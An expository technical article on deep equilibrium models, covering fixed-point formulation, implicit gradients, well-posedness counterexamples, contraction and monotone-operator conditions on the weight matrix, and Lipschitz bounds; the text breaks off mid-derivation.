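# Deep equilibrium models and Lipschitz-constrained networks: guaranteeing a unique solution and bounded sensitivity

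## Networks defined by a fixed point, and how they can fail

A deep equilibrium model (DEQ) is a neural network whose hidden state is a fixed point of one layer, meaning a state that the layer maps to itself for a given input. Most networks compute their output in a set number of steps, one per layer, whereas a DEQ uses a numerical solver to find the fixed point. This design needs little memory during training and includes most familiar architectures as special cases. However, the fixed-point equation may have no solution or several, and the solver can miss the solution even when there is exactly one. Layered networks do not have this problem, but they share a second one with DEQs, which is that a tiny change to an image or sensor reading can alter the output a great deal. Conditions on the weight matrices can rule out both problems, and much of the mathematics is the same.

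### From stacked layers to an equation

An ordinary layer multiplies a vector of hidden values by a weight matrix, adds a bias vector and applies an activation function σ to each entry. Common choices of σ are the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which is max(0, v), and the hyperbolic tangent, tanh. In a weight-tied network every layer has the same weight matrix W. If each layer also receives the input x again, through a second matrix U, the state after k + 1 layers is

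z(k+1) = σ(W z(k) + Ux + b).

Adding the input at every layer, through the Ux term, matters more as the stack gets deeper. If the layer shrinks the distance between any two states by a fixed factor, a very deep stack without this term would end in nearly the same state for every input.

Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2019), in *Deep Equilibrium Models*, ran trained weight-tied networks to great depth and found that the later layers changed the state less and less. They therefore dropped the stack and solved for its limit directly. A state that no longer changes satisfies

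z = σ(Wz + Ux + b), y = W_o z + b_y,

where y is the output. The layers in their own experiments were more elaborate, a transformer block or a gated convolution, but most of the theory of guarantees concerns this simple form. El Ghaoui, Gu and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Deep Learning*, study the same equation with an extra direct path from input to output. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2020), in *Lipschitz-Bounded Equilibrium Networks*, point out that its solutions are also the rest points of the differential equation dz/dt = −z + σ(Wz + Ux + b), which opens the problem to the methods that control engineers use on feedback systems.

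An ordinary feedforward network fits the equation exactly. Take three hidden layers, z_1 = σ(W_1 x + b_1), z_2 = σ(W_2 z_1 + b_2) and z_3 = σ(W_3 z_2 + b_3), and stack their states into one long vector z = (z_1, z_2, z_3). The weights become

```
    |  0    0    0  |         | W_1 |
W = | W_2   0    0  |     U = |  0  |
    |  0   W_3   0  |         |  0  |
```

W is strictly block lower-triangular, so the first block of the equation gives z_1 from the input alone, the second gives z_2 from z_1, and so on. This substitution is the usual forward pass. A solution always exists and is unique, however large the weights are, and simple iteration finds it in three steps from any starting point. El Ghaoui and colleagues write convolutional, residual and recurrent networks in the same way, with somewhat more general activation maps where needed. A full matrix W adds feedback among the neurons, and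 the existence and uniqueness of a solution are then no longer guaranteed.

### Computing the output and the gradient

The simplest solver, forward iteration, applies the layer repeatedly until the state stops changing. A root finder can be faster. It looks for a zero of the residual g(z) = σ(Wz + Ux + b) − z, the amount by which the layer would still change the state. Newton's method solves a linear system with the derivative of g at every step, and the computation time grows with the cube of the number of neurons. Bai and colleagues used Broyden's method, which keeps an estimate of the inverse derivative and corrects it with little computation after each step. Their estimate starts at minus the identity matrix, so the first full step is one application of the layer. The solver stops when the residual falls below a tolerance or the iterations run out. Many later implementations use Anderson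 acceleration, which, as *DEFlow* (2026) describes, uses past iterates and residuals to speed up the solve.

Training needs the gradient of a loss ℓ with respect to the weights. One could differentiate through every solver step, but that means storing every intermediate state. The implicit function theorem offers a shortcut. Suppose the bias changes by a small amount δb. The state must shift by some δz that keeps the equation true, and to first order

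δz = J(W δz + δb), or (I − JW) δz = J δb,

where J is the diagonal matrix of activation slopes at the solution. If I − JW is invertible, this linear system determines δz. For the gradient of the loss it is enough to solve one transposed system,

(I − JW)ᵀ u = (∂ℓ/∂z)ᵀ,

after which Ju is the gradient for b, (Ju)zᵀ the gradient for W, and UᵀJu the gradient for the input. Nothing here refers to the path by which the solver arrived, so the computer has to keep only the input, the weights and the final state. In the feedforward case, substitution in the transposed system runs from the last layer to the first and is ordinary backpropagation.

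Implicit differentiation requires the layer to be continuously differentiable near the solution. ReLU is not differentiable at zero, so *Monotone operator equilibrium networks* (Winston and Kolter, 2020) uses a generalized derivative there. The result is also local. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026), which studies networks that apply one block repeatedly, notes that implicit differentiation follows a single branch of equilibria, while backpropagation through all the steps differentiates the finite path the network took. Finally, the gradient formula is exact only at an exact solution, so stopping the solver early introduces error into the gradient.

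The main practical result of the 2019 paper was the saving in memory. Bai and colleagues tested DEQs on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with more than 100 million words, and measured perplexity, a score for next-word prediction in which lower is better. A 70-layer TrellisNet, a weight-tied convolutional network, needed 24.7 GB of memory in training and reached a perplexity of 29.2. The DEQ version needed 3.3 GB and reached 29.0. Compared with a 16-layer Transformer-XL, the DEQ cut memory from 8.5 to 2.7 GB at nearly equal perplexity (24.2 and 24.3). The largest memory saving they reported was 88 percent. However, the DEQ took 2.82 times as long to train and 1.76 times as long to run as an 18-layer transformer. These models were medium-sized, and the study did not test a DEQ comparable to the largest Transformer-XL of the day, which had a perplexity of 18.7. *Reversible Deep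 Equilibrium Models* (2025) has since clearly improved on the original DEQ's score on the same data, with 3.75 times fewer evaluations of the layer.

The solver converged in these experiments, but no theorem guaranteed that it would. Bai and colleagues write that the layer generally "needs to be stable and constrained", and they relied on gates and layer normalization, which limit the range of the state, to keep it so. The number of solver iterations increased during training, and they suggest this may be because training enlarges the derivative of the layer. Winston and Kolter saw standard DEQs diverge within a few epochs on a different task. *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* (2026) still identifies the lack of a guaranteed unique solution as the reason why solvers for general DEQs have no guarantee of converging and require an unpredictable amount of computation.

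### One neuron with two solutions, or none

A single ReLU neuron with a connection to itself is enough to show how the equation fails. Let b stand for the whole constant term, input included, so that

z = max(0, wz + b).

The equation z = max(0, wz + b) has two solutions, z = 0 and z = 1, when w = 2 and b = −1, because max(0, −1) = 0 and max(0, 2 − 1) = 1. When w = 2 and b = 1, it has no solution, because z cannot be negative and 2z + 1 is greater than z for every z ≥ 0.

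When w is below 1, a positive solution must satisfy z = wz + b, so z = b/(1 − w), which is positive exactly when b is positive. The value z = 0 is a solution exactly when b is zero or negative, so every b has exactly one solution. The case w = 1 also fails, since every non-negative z is a solution when b = 0 and there is no solution when b is positive. A network is well-posed if it has exactly one fixed point for every input and bias, so this neuron is well-posed exactly when w < 1. El Ghaoui and colleagues extend this result to any number of ReLU neurons whose matrix W is triangular. Such a network is well-posed if and only if all the diagonal entries of W are below 1, however large the off-diagonal entries are.

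The guarantee has to hold for every input because whether a solution exists can depend on the input. With w = 2, the neuron has two solutions when b is negative and none when b is positive. Since b contains the term Ux, a DEQ with such a neuron could have a solution for every training example but none for a new input.

When there are two solutions, the output depends on the solver. With w = 2 and b = −1 as before, forward iteration from z = 0.9 gives 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and then 0, where it stays, while Newton's method from the same starting point reaches 1 in a single step. More generally, as Borisevich (2026) states in *Certified Inference and Training for Deep Equilibrium Networks*, if there are several equilibria and no rule for selecting one, the relation between input and output is not a function. This is a serious defect in a network that steers a machine, so Calafiore and El Ghaoui (2026),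 in *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers*, make well-posedness the first requirement on such a controller.

The activation slope is 1 at z = 1 and 0 at z = 0, so 1 − Jw equals −1 at the first solution and 1 at the second. Both values are nonzero, so the gradient formula returns a finite result at either solution, and training can continue without any sign that the model has two solutions.

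A bounded activation such as tanh removes one of the failures, the lack of a solution. The equation z = tanh(wz + b) always has at least one solution because a continuous map from a closed interval into itself must have a fixed point, and Brouwer's theorem extends this to higher dimensions. But it can have several. With w = 2 and b = 0, the solutions are 0 and about ±0.96. If b then falls slowly, the upper solution decreases until it meets the middle one at b ≈ −0.53 and z ≈ 0.71, where both vanish. A solver following the upper solution must then jump to the only one left, near −0.99. At the meeting point 1 − Jw is zero, so the implicit gradient grows without bound as b approaches the jump.

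### Existence, convergence and sensitivity

People call a DEQ "stable" to mean any of three things: a unique solution exists, the chosen solver reaches it, or the solution changes little when the input changes. The example of the single ReLU neuron shows that these are distinct properties.

With w = −2 and b = 1, the neuron is well-posed and its solution is z = 1/3, but forward iteration from 0 alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Averaging each new value with the old one gives the sequence 0, 0.5, 0.25, 0.375, …, which converges to 1/3. The weights alone determine whether a solution exists, but whether the iteration converges to it also depends on the solver. Winston and Kolter note that forward iteration can also fail on their networks, even though these have a unique fixed point by construction.

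A solver can also converge without doing any useful computation. *The Equilibrium Is the Initialization* (2026) documents this in a DEQ with physics-structured dynamics. The solver's starting point was already the equilibrium, so the model copied its initial state to the output.

A norm ‖v‖ measures the length of a vector v. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of squares, the maximum norm is the largest absolute entry, and a positive definite matrix P defines a weighted norm, the square root of vᵀPv. A vector norm also defines a matrix norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The Lipschitz constant measures a network's sensitivity as the largest ratio of output change to input change, ‖y_a − y_b‖/‖x_a − x_b‖, over all pairs of different inputs. Any number γ at least as large is a Lipschitz bound. If γ = 5, changing any input by a vector of length 0.1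 moves the output by at most 0.5. The exact constant is usually impractical to compute. Manchester, Revay and Wang (2021), in *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning*, recall that computing it is NP-hard even for feedforward networks, so practical work concerns bounds.

For the ReLU neuron with w < 1, the Lipschitz constant from b to z is 1/(1 − w). At w = 0.99 the neuron is well-posed and forward iteration converges from any starting point, but a small change in a positive b changes the solution by a hundred times as much. The iteration is also slow. Each step removes only one percent of the error, so reducing the error a hundredfold takes about 460 steps. Feedforward networks show even more clearly that a unique solution can be highly sensitive, because they always have a unique solution, which the forward pass always finds, but large weights can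 make them arbitrarily sensitive.

Bounds on sensitivity rest on one more assumption, about σ. An activation is slope-restricted in [0, 1] if every chord of its graph has a slope in that interval:

0 ≤ (σ(p) − σ(q))/(p − q) ≤ 1 for all p ≠ q.

ReLU, tanh and the logistic sigmoid satisfy this condition. GELU does not, because its slope ranges from about −0.13 to 1.13. This is a limitation because GELU-style functions have become standard in transformers, as Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues observe in *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026).

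The assumption ties uniqueness and sensitivity to a single family of matrices. Let z_a and z_b be solutions for the inputs x_a and x_b, and write Δz and Δx for the differences. Each neuron's output difference is some slope between 0 and 1 times the difference in what enters the activation. With those slopes on the diagonal of a matrix S,

(I − SW) Δz = SU Δx.

Suppose I − SW is invertible for every diagonal S with entries in [0, 1]. Then equal inputs force Δz = 0, so no input can have two solutions. The output difference is W_o(I − SW)⁻¹SU Δx, and the largest norm of that matrix product over all S is a Lipschitz bound. For the single neuron, 1 − sw must be nonzero for every s in [0, 1], which holds exactly when w < 1, the same boundary as before. The implicit gradient involves a matrix of the same form, but only at the slopes J of one solution, which is why it could be well defined at both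 solutions when a neuron has two.

The determinant of I − SW is linear in each slope separately, so it is positive for every S if it is positive whenever all the slopes are 0 or 1. But n neurons have 2ⁿ such combinations, about 10³⁰ for n = 100, which is too many to check. Practical guarantees instead use a single inequality on W that a computer can verify or enforce, though this inequality also excludes some well-posed networks.

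## Guaranteeing a solution by contraction in a norm

The simplest way to guarantee a solution is to make the layer bring any two states closer together. For a fixed input, write the layer as f(z) = σ(Wz + Ux + b). It is a contraction if, in some fixed norm and for some factor κ below 1,

‖f(z) − f(z′)‖ ≤ κ ‖z − z′‖ for all z and z′.

By the Banach fixed-point theorem, such a map has exactly one fixed point z*, and forward iteration converges to it from any starting point.

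### The theorem and the error of a solver

Two fixed points at a distance d from each other would satisfy d ≤ κd, which forces d = 0, so there is at most one. To see that there is one, iterate z(k+1) = f(z(k)) from any start. Each step is at most κ times as long as the step before it. The steps taken after z(k) therefore have a total length of at most

κᵏ (1 + κ + κ² + …) ‖z(1) − z(0)‖ = κᵏ/(1 − κ) · ‖z(1) − z(0)‖,

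which tends to zero. The sequence has a limit, and because f is continuous the limit is a fixed point. The error shrinks by at least the factor κ at every step, so ‖z(k) − z*‖ ≤ κᵏ ‖z(0) − z*‖.

A solver cannot measure its distance to z*, but it can measure the size of the residual f(z) − z. Borisevich proves that every state ẑ satisfies

‖ẑ − z*‖ ≤ ‖ẑ − f(ẑ)‖ / (1 − κ).

The distance from ẑ to z* is at most the distance from ẑ to f(ẑ) plus the distance from f(ẑ) to f(z*) = z*. The second distance is at most κ‖ẑ − z*‖, and moving this term to the left-hand side gives the bound. The bound holds however the solver found ẑ, so it also applies to Broyden's method and Anderson acceleration.

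The neuron z = max(0, 0.99z + 1) has the solution z = 100. At ẑ = 99.9 the layer returns 99.901, so the residual is 0.001 but the error is 0.1, which is the largest error the bound 0.001/(1 − 0.99) allows. Without a known κ below 1, a small residual does not guarantee that a solution is nearby, or even that one exists. For example, the neuron z = max(0, z + 0.001) has a residual of 0.001 at every non-negative state but no solution.

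If rounding can make the computed layer output wrong by up to ε, the true residual may exceed the computed one by ε, so the error is at most (computed residual + ε)/(1 − κ). With κ = 0.99 and ε = 10⁻⁶, even a computed residual of zero guarantees only that the error is at most 10⁻⁴. Borisevich shows that if every update of the iteration is off by at most ν, the error after k steps is at most κᵏ times the initial error plus ν/(1 − κ). More steps therefore cannot bring this bound below ν/(1 − κ).

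Contraction is sufficient for a unique solution but not necessary. For example, the neuron with w = −2 has a unique solution for every b, although its layer doubles some distances. *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* therefore overstates the theorem by stating that it guarantees a unique solution "only if" the map is a contraction.

### Norms, row sums and absolute values

An activation with slopes between 0 and 1 never increases the difference between two numbers. If two states differ by Δz, each entry of the difference between their outputs is therefore no larger in size than the same entry of WΔz. It follows that

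‖f(z) − f(z′)‖ ≤ ‖WΔz‖ ≤ ‖W‖ ‖Δz‖

in the Euclidean norm and in the maximum norm, so the layer is a contraction whenever the corresponding matrix norm of W is below 1. For the Euclidean norm this is the spectral norm, the largest singular value of W. For the maximum norm it is the largest absolute row sum, the maximum over i of Σ_j |w_ij|.

Neither condition implies the other. A 45-degree rotation scaled by 0.9 has a spectral norm of 0.9 but a row sum of 1.27. A matrix whose two rows are both (0.9, 0) has a row sum of 0.9 but a spectral norm of 1.27. Row sums take less computation. *Incremental stability in p=1 and p=∞* (Kuang and Lin, 2026) gives a figure on the order of d² operations for a d × d matrix, about the same as one forward pass, compared with d³ for eigenvalue methods.

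El Ghaoui and colleagues give a condition weaker than the one on row sums. Let |W| be the matrix of absolute values of the entries of W. A matrix with no negative entries has a real eigenvalue at least as large as the absolute value of any other, its Perron–Frobenius eigenvalue, here λ(|W|). The network is well-posed, and forward iteration converges, if λ(|W|) < 1. To prove it, compare successive steps entry by entry:

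|z(k+1) − z(k)| ≤ |W| |z(k) − z(k−1)|.

After k steps the matrix on the right is |W|ᵏ, which tends to zero geometrically as k grows if λ(|W|) is below 1.

El Ghaoui's condition, λ(|W|) < 1, also amounts to contraction in a norm, but one suited to the network. This norm assigns each neuron a positive weight d_i and measures a state by the largest |z_i|/d_i. The layer contracts if Σ_j |w_ij| d_j/d_i is below 1 for every i. By the Collatz–Wielandt formula, λ(|W|) is the smallest value that the largest of these sums can reach or approach as the weights vary. The condition is therefore the row-sum condition with a free choice of unit for each neuron. With ReLU, changing the units leaves the output unchanged if U and W_o are rescaled to match W, because max(0, dv) = d·max(0, v) for positive d. Every ReLU network with λ(|W|) < 1 thus has an equivalent whose row sums are all below 1.

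Suitable weights d_i are easy to find. Borisevich chooses a κ between λ(|W|) and 1, solves the linear system (κI − |W|)d = (1, …, 1) and checks that every d_i is positive. The solution d then satisfies |W|d < κd, which proves the contraction.

### A triangular example

The matrix

```
W = | 0   4  |
    | 0  0.5 |
```

has a spectral norm of 4.03 and a row sum of 4, so it fails both norm conditions by a wide margin. But W has no negative entries and is triangular, so λ(|W|) is its largest diagonal entry, 0.5, and the network is well-posed.

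If σ is ReLU and the constant term is (0, 1), the solution is (8, 2). Forward iteration from (8, 1) goes to (4, 1.5), then (6, 1.75), then (7, 1.875). The Euclidean error rises from 1 to 4.03 on the first step and halves on each step after that. In the weighted norm with d = (8, 1), the error halves on every step, from 1 to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125.

The connection of 4 could be arbitrarily large. Borisevich considers two tanh neurons in which the first has a self-connection of 1/2 and feeds the second with weight M. The layer is a contraction with factor at most 1/2 in the norm max(|z_1|, |z_2|/(4M)), whatever the value of M. M affects only accuracy, because an error in the first neuron can grow M-fold when passed to the second. If M = 2^L, the solver needs about L extra binary digits.

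El Ghaoui's exact condition for triangular ReLU networks, diagonal entries below 1, follows by substitution. With an upper-triangular W, neuron i receives signals only from itself and from later neurons, so one can solve for the last neuron first and work backwards:

z_i = max(0, b_i + Σ_{j>i} w_ij z_j) / (1 − w_ii),

where b includes the input term. Each step is the one-neuron problem, which is well-posed exactly when w_ii < 1. The absolute-value condition misses part of this class. A diagonal entry of −2 makes λ(|W|) at least 2, although a ReLU neuron with w = −2 is well-posed.

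The argument extends from single neurons to groups. For any activation that acts on each entry separately, El Ghaoui and colleagues prove that a block-triangular network is well-posed if and only if each diagonal block is. Feeding the output of one well-posed network into another therefore gives a well-posed network, but connecting the two in a loop may not. For example, two ReLU neurons without self-connections are each well-posed on their own. If the first receives twice the output of the second, minus 1, and the second copies the first, then z_1 = max(0, 2z_1 − 1), which is the earlier equation with two solutions.

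### Negative self-connections

A neuron that inhibits itself makes the network more stable, but absolute values count the self-connection as if it were excitation. Jafarpour, Davydov and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Implicit Networks via Non-Euclidean Contractions*, keep the sign of the diagonal. Their condition is

μ(W) = max_i ( w_ii + Σ_{j≠i} |w_ij| d_j/d_i ) < 1

for some positive weights d. A neuron with w_ii = −3 can then receive connections from other neurons with a weighted absolute sum of up to, but not including, 4.

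Forward iteration may fail on such a network, so they use the averaged iteration

z(k+1) = (1 − α) z(k) + α σ(W z(k) + Ux + b),

which has the same fixed points. Consider two states with difference Δz, and let s_i, between 0 and 1, again be the slope of neuron i's activation between them. After one averaged step, entry i of the difference is

(1 − α + α s_i w_ii) Δz_i + α s_i Σ_{j≠i} w_ij Δz_j.

The coefficient of Δz_i is non-negative for every slope if the step size α is at most 1/(1 − w_min), where w_min is the most negative diagonal entry of W, or 0 if no entry is negative. A negative w_ii then reduces the coefficient's size instead of adding to it. Adding up the coefficients shows that each step multiplies the weighted maximum norm of Δz by at most 1 − α(1 − μ₊), where μ₊ = max(μ(W), 0).

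For the neuron with w = −2 and b = 1, on which forward iteration fails, this gives α = 1/3 and a guaranteed factor of 2/3. Starting from z = 0, the averaged iteration with this α reaches the solution in one step.

With the best weights, μ(W) equals, or comes arbitrarily close to, the largest real eigenvalue of the matrix formed by replacing W's off-diagonal entries with their absolute values. If W is triangular, that matrix's eigenvalues are W's diagonal entries, so the condition of Jafarpour and colleagues matches the exact ReLU condition. The following table compares the conditions on four matrices, each written with semicolons between its rows. A value below 1 guarantees well-posedness.

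| W | Spectral norm | Largest absolute row sum | λ(\|W\|) | μ(W), best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.64, −0.64; 0.64, 0.64) | 0.9 | 1.27 | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| (0, 4; 0, 0.5) | 4.03 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (−3, 2; 2, −3) | 5 | 5 | 5 | −1 |
| (0, −2; 2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The last network is well-posed but fails every test. Its two neurons influence each other with opposite signs, and the tests don't depend on the signs of off-diagonal entries, whatever the weights d. Kuang and Lin show that a two-dimensional linear differential equation with a diagonalizable matrix and eigenvalues −a ± bi contracts in some weighted maximum norm exactly when |b| < a, meaning that it decays faster than it rotates. For the last network, dz/dt = −z + Wz has eigenvalues −1 ± 2i, so it rotates too fast to contract in any such norm. Monotonicity, the Euclidean counterpart of the contraction condition, does cover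 this case.

The same quantity bounds the sensitivity of the output. Jafarpour, Davydov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Training and Verification of Implicit Neural Networks*, give the Lipschitz bound

γ = (d_max/d_min) · ‖U‖ ‖W_o‖ / (1 − μ₊)

in the maximum norm, where d_max and d_min are the largest and smallest weights. In the triangular example with U = W_o = I, the best weights give γ = 16, while the true constant for ReLU is 9. Heavily unequal weights can thus prove that a solution exists and still leave a loose bound on sensitivity.

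For training, the 2021 paper takes all weights d_i equal to 1 and writes

W = T − diag(Σ_j |t_ij|) + cI,

where T is an arbitrary square matrix and c < 1 is a chosen constant. Each row then satisfies w_ii + Σ_{j≠i} |w_ij| = c + t_ii − |t_ii| ≤ c, so the condition holds whatever values training gives to T. A formula of this kind, which turns unconstrained parameters into weights that always satisfy an inequality, is a direct parameterization.

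Jafarpour and colleagues compared their network, NEMON, with a row-sum-constrained network and with Winston and Kolter's monotone network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. All three had 100 ReLU neurons and the same margin of 0.05. Averaged over five runs, the best accuracies were 97.72 percent for NEMON, 97.21 for the row-sum network and 97.62 for the monotone network. NEMON's larger set of allowed matrices improved accuracy by about half a percentage point over the row-sum network, but by only 0.1 point over the monotone network. Each training pass through the data took 9.8 seconds for NEMON and 5.8 for the row-sum network. Adding a penalty on the Lipschitz bound reduced that bound about a hundredfold.

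On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, convolutional NEMON networks had better robustness certificates than the monotone network against changes that are small in every pixel. This comparison was biased toward NEMON because the monotone network had only a Euclidean bound, which had to be multiplied by the square root of the number of input values, about 55 for these images, to convert it to the maximum norm. NEMON also kept more of its accuracy under an actual attack, a result that does not depend on this conversion.

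### Keeping the condition during training

An ordinary gradient step can lower the loss while pushing W out of the permitted set. In *Gradient Descent Optimizes Infinite-Depth ReLU Implicit Networks with Linear Widths*, Gao and Gao (2022) attribute solvers' need for more and more iterations during training mainly to the changing norm of W.

One remedy is to project W after every update, replacing it with the nearest matrix that satisfies the constraint. For the row-sum constraint, this means solving a separate small problem for each row. Projecting onto the set of matrices with λ(|W|) < 1 is much harder because that set is not convex, but a ReLU network loses nothing by using the stricter row-sum constraint, because of the rescaling described above. The drawback of projection is that it adds an optimization problem to every iteration, as Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Global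 Convergence Theory for Deep ReLU Implicit Networks via Over-Parameterization*.

Another remedy is to multiply W by a factor that brings its norm below 1. Recomputing this factor at each step requires estimating the norm each time, which Gao and Gao consider too computationally demanding. *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* instead builds control of the Lipschitz constant into the layer of an image model. Direct parameterizations, such as the one for NEMON, also avoid this repeated rescaling.

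In a sufficiently wide network, gradient descent may need no correction at all. Gao and colleagues study ReLU networks with n neurons and W = (s/√n)A, where s is a fixed small number and training changes A. They assume that

- the entries of A and of the input weights start as independent standard Gaussian numbers, and the output weights as random signs;
- the N training inputs have length 1 and no two are parallel;
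- the loss is the squared error, and the step size is small, of order 1/N²;
- the width n is at least of order N², up to a logarithmic factor and a constant that depends on the data.

With high probability, the spectral norm of A is then at most c√n at the start of training, for some constant c, and at most 2c√n throughout. If s is at most 1/(4c), the spectral norm of W never exceeds 1/2. The layer therefore remains a contraction throughout training, and the training loss falls to zero at a geometric rate.

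In the proof, each of the two conclusions helps establish the other. As long as the norm is bounded, the equilibrium exists and the loss falls geometrically. This geometric decrease limits the sum of the gradients, and therefore how far A can move. In a wide enough network, that distance is too small to take the norm past its bound.

The norm of W also stayed close to its initial value in experiments, where Gao and colleagues trained on 1,000 images from two classes of each of four image collections. The theorem's main weakness is the width it requires. For N = 1,000 examples, a width of order N² means about a million neurons, before any constants. Gao and Gao reduce the requirement to order N, but only for special starting points, such as when A is a multiple of the identity and the output weights are zero. Their result still requires order N² for ordinary random starting points.

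Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Gradient descent dynamics for deep equilibrium models*, need neither great width nor a small norm, but their main theorem is about linear networks, z = Wz + Ux with output z. Such a network is well-posed exactly when I − W is invertible. They prove that gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent for very small steps, leaves the matrix

C = (I − W)(I − W)ᵀ + UUᵀ

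unchanged. The network computes the linear map M = (I − W)⁻¹U, and substituting U = (I − W)M gives C = (I − W)(I + MMᵀ)(I − W)ᵀ. Taking determinants,

det(I − W)² = det C / det(I + MMᵀ).

If I − W is invertible at the start, det C is positive and stays positive. The loss never rises, which keeps M bounded if the training inputs vary in every direction. The right-hand side therefore stays away from zero, so I − W never becomes singular. Gradient descent with small enough steps also keeps I − W invertible and reaches the best linear fit. The norm of W may well exceed 1 during training. The equilibrium still exists in that case, but forward iteration may not find it. The theorem assumes that the solver computes the equilibrium exactly.

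For a nonlinear activation, the result is local and covers only one neuron. It assumes that the data come from a neuron whose self-connection w* satisfies |w*| < 1, and that the activation is smooth and strictly increasing with slopes of at most 1, which excludes ReLU. If training starts within a distance of 1 − |w*| from the true parameters, that distance only shrinks, so the self-connection stays below 1 in absolute value and the neuron remains a contraction throughout training.

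## Monotone operator networks: a unique solution without a contracting layer

The two-neuron network with W = (0, −2; 2, 0) is well-posed although it fails every contraction test. Winston and Kolter replace the limit on the size of W with a one-sided condition that this network passes. For some number m > 0, they require

I − (W + Wᵀ)/2 ⪰ mI,

where A ⪰ B means that the symmetric matrix A − B has no negative eigenvalue. An equivalent form is vᵀWv ≤ (1 − m)‖v‖² for every vector v. A network that satisfies this condition is a monotone operator equilibrium network, or monDEQ.

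Any W with a spectral norm below 1 satisfies the condition with m = 1 − ‖W‖, because vᵀWv is at most ‖W‖‖v‖². Some matrices with much larger norms also satisfy it. If two neurons influence each other with equal strength and opposite signs, their contributions to vᵀWv cancel, so the connection can be arbitrarily strong. For example, (0, −2; 2, 0) satisfies the condition with m = 1. Self-inhibition also lowers vᵀWv, so (−3, 2; 2, −3) has m = 2 although its spectral norm is 5.

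### Activations as proximal operators

A map F is monotone if the inner product of F(z) − F(z′) with z − z′ is never negative. It is strongly monotone with constant m if that inner product is always at least m‖z − z′‖². For a function of one variable, monotone means non-decreasing.

Write h = Ux + b for the part of the equation that does not depend on the state, and let

F(z) = (I − W)z − h.

If two states differ by Δz, the inner product is Δzᵀ(I − W)Δz. The condition on W is therefore equivalent to F being strongly monotone with constant m.

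The activation supplies another monotone operator. The proximal operator of a convex function f maps a number v to the u that minimizes

½(u − v)² + f(u),

which is a compromise between staying close to v and making f small. ReLU is the proximal operator of the function that equals 0 for u ≥ 0 and infinity for u < 0, since the minimizer is then the non-negative number nearest to v.

At the minimizer z, the difference v − z must be a subgradient of f, meaning the slope of a line that touches the graph of f at z and never rises above it. Let G(z) be the set of subgradients of f at z, taken entry by entry if z is a vector. Then z = σ(v) is equivalent to v − z ∈ G(z). For ReLU, G(z) contains only 0 if z is positive, and all nonpositive numbers if z = 0. For tanh, G(z) is the single number artanh(z) − z, which increases with z.

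Substituting v = Wz + h turns the fixed-point equation into

0 ∈ F(z) + G(z).

With ReLU, this means that each neuron has either z_i > 0 and F_i(z) = 0, or z_i = 0 and F_i(z) ≥ 0. Operator splitting methods, long used in convex optimization, find a zero of F + G by handling F and G separately.

Winston and Kolter assume that the activation is a proximal operator, which sounds more restrictive than it is. Revay and colleagues prove that the proximal operators of convex functions of one variable are exactly the activations with slopes in [0, 1]. The part needed here is short. If z_a = σ(v_a) and z_b = σ(v_b), the slope restriction gives

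(v_a − v_b)(z_a − z_b) ≥ (z_a − z_b)².

Moving everything to the left shows that the product of (v_a − z_a) − (v_b − z_b) and z_a − z_b is nonnegative, so G is monotone. GELU is therefore excluded here too.

### Uniqueness and a formula for the weights

If the same input had two equilibria, z_a and z_b, then F(z_a) + g_a = 0 and F(z_b) + g_b = 0 for some g_a in G(z_a) and g_b in G(z_b). Subtracting these equations and taking the inner product with Δz = z_a − z_b gives ⟨F(z_a) − F(z_b), Δz⟩ + ⟨g_a − g_b, Δz⟩ = 0. The first term is at least m‖Δz‖² and the second is at least 0, so Δz = 0 and there is at most one equilibrium. Existence will follow from the convergence of a solver.

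The condition must also survive training. According to Kolter, in *Deep neural networks via monotone operators*, most common random initializations satisfy it for some positive m, but ordinary training quickly violates it. Winston and Kolter therefore use a direct parameterization,

W = (1 − m)I − AᵀA + B − Bᵀ,

with arbitrary square matrices A and B. The symmetric part of this W is (1 − m)I − AᵀA, so I − (W + Wᵀ)/2 equals mI + AᵀA. Since vᵀAᵀAv = ‖Av‖² is never negative, the condition holds for every choice of A and B.

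The formula can also produce every permitted matrix. If W satisfies the condition, (1 − m)I − (W + Wᵀ)/2 has no negative eigenvalue, and any such matrix has the form AᵀA. The antisymmetric part of W, (W − Wᵀ)/2, equals B − Bᵀ for B = W/2 and many other choices of B. Together, A and B have about twice as many entries as W needs. Making them triangular would remove the excess, but Winston and Kolter found that this made little difference. They rescaled A and B during training because W is quadratic in A and linear in B, which can put the gradients on different scales.

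The condition is sufficient for a unique solution, but not necessary. Revay and colleagues consider the triangular matrix (0, w_12; 0, w_22), for which the condition holds only if w_12² < 4(1 − w_22). But with ReLU, the network is well-posed whenever w_22 < 1, for any w_12. *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks* (Li, Leong and Chaffey, 2026) is therefore wrong to describe m > 0 as necessary for well-posedness.

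The condition excludes many feedforward networks too. If one neuron feeds another with weight w and there are no other connections, the condition requires |w| < 2, although the forward pass works for any w. Giving each neuron its own positive weight in the inner product removes this restriction, and Revay and colleagues base their networks on that idea.

### A damped iteration

Forward-backward splitting first takes a step of size α against F and then applies the activation:

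z(k+1) = σ_α((1 − α) z(k) + α(W z(k) + h)).

Here σ_α is the proximal operator of αf, so σ_1 = σ. For ReLU, σ_α is ReLU for every α. For tanh, σ_α(v) is the solution z of z + α(artanh(z) − z) = v. The solver must solve this scalar equation for each neuron at every step. With α = 1 the method is plain forward iteration, and smaller values of α damp the iteration.

The damping leaves the equilibria unchanged. A fixed point satisfies z = σ_α(z − αF(z)), which means −αF(z) ∈ αG(z), and dividing by α gives the original inclusion.

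Now take two states with difference Δz and let L = ‖I − W‖ be the spectral norm of I − W. Before the activation, the squared length of the new difference is

‖Δz − α(I − W)Δz‖² = ‖Δz‖² − 2α Δzᵀ(I − W)Δz + α²‖(I − W)Δz‖²,

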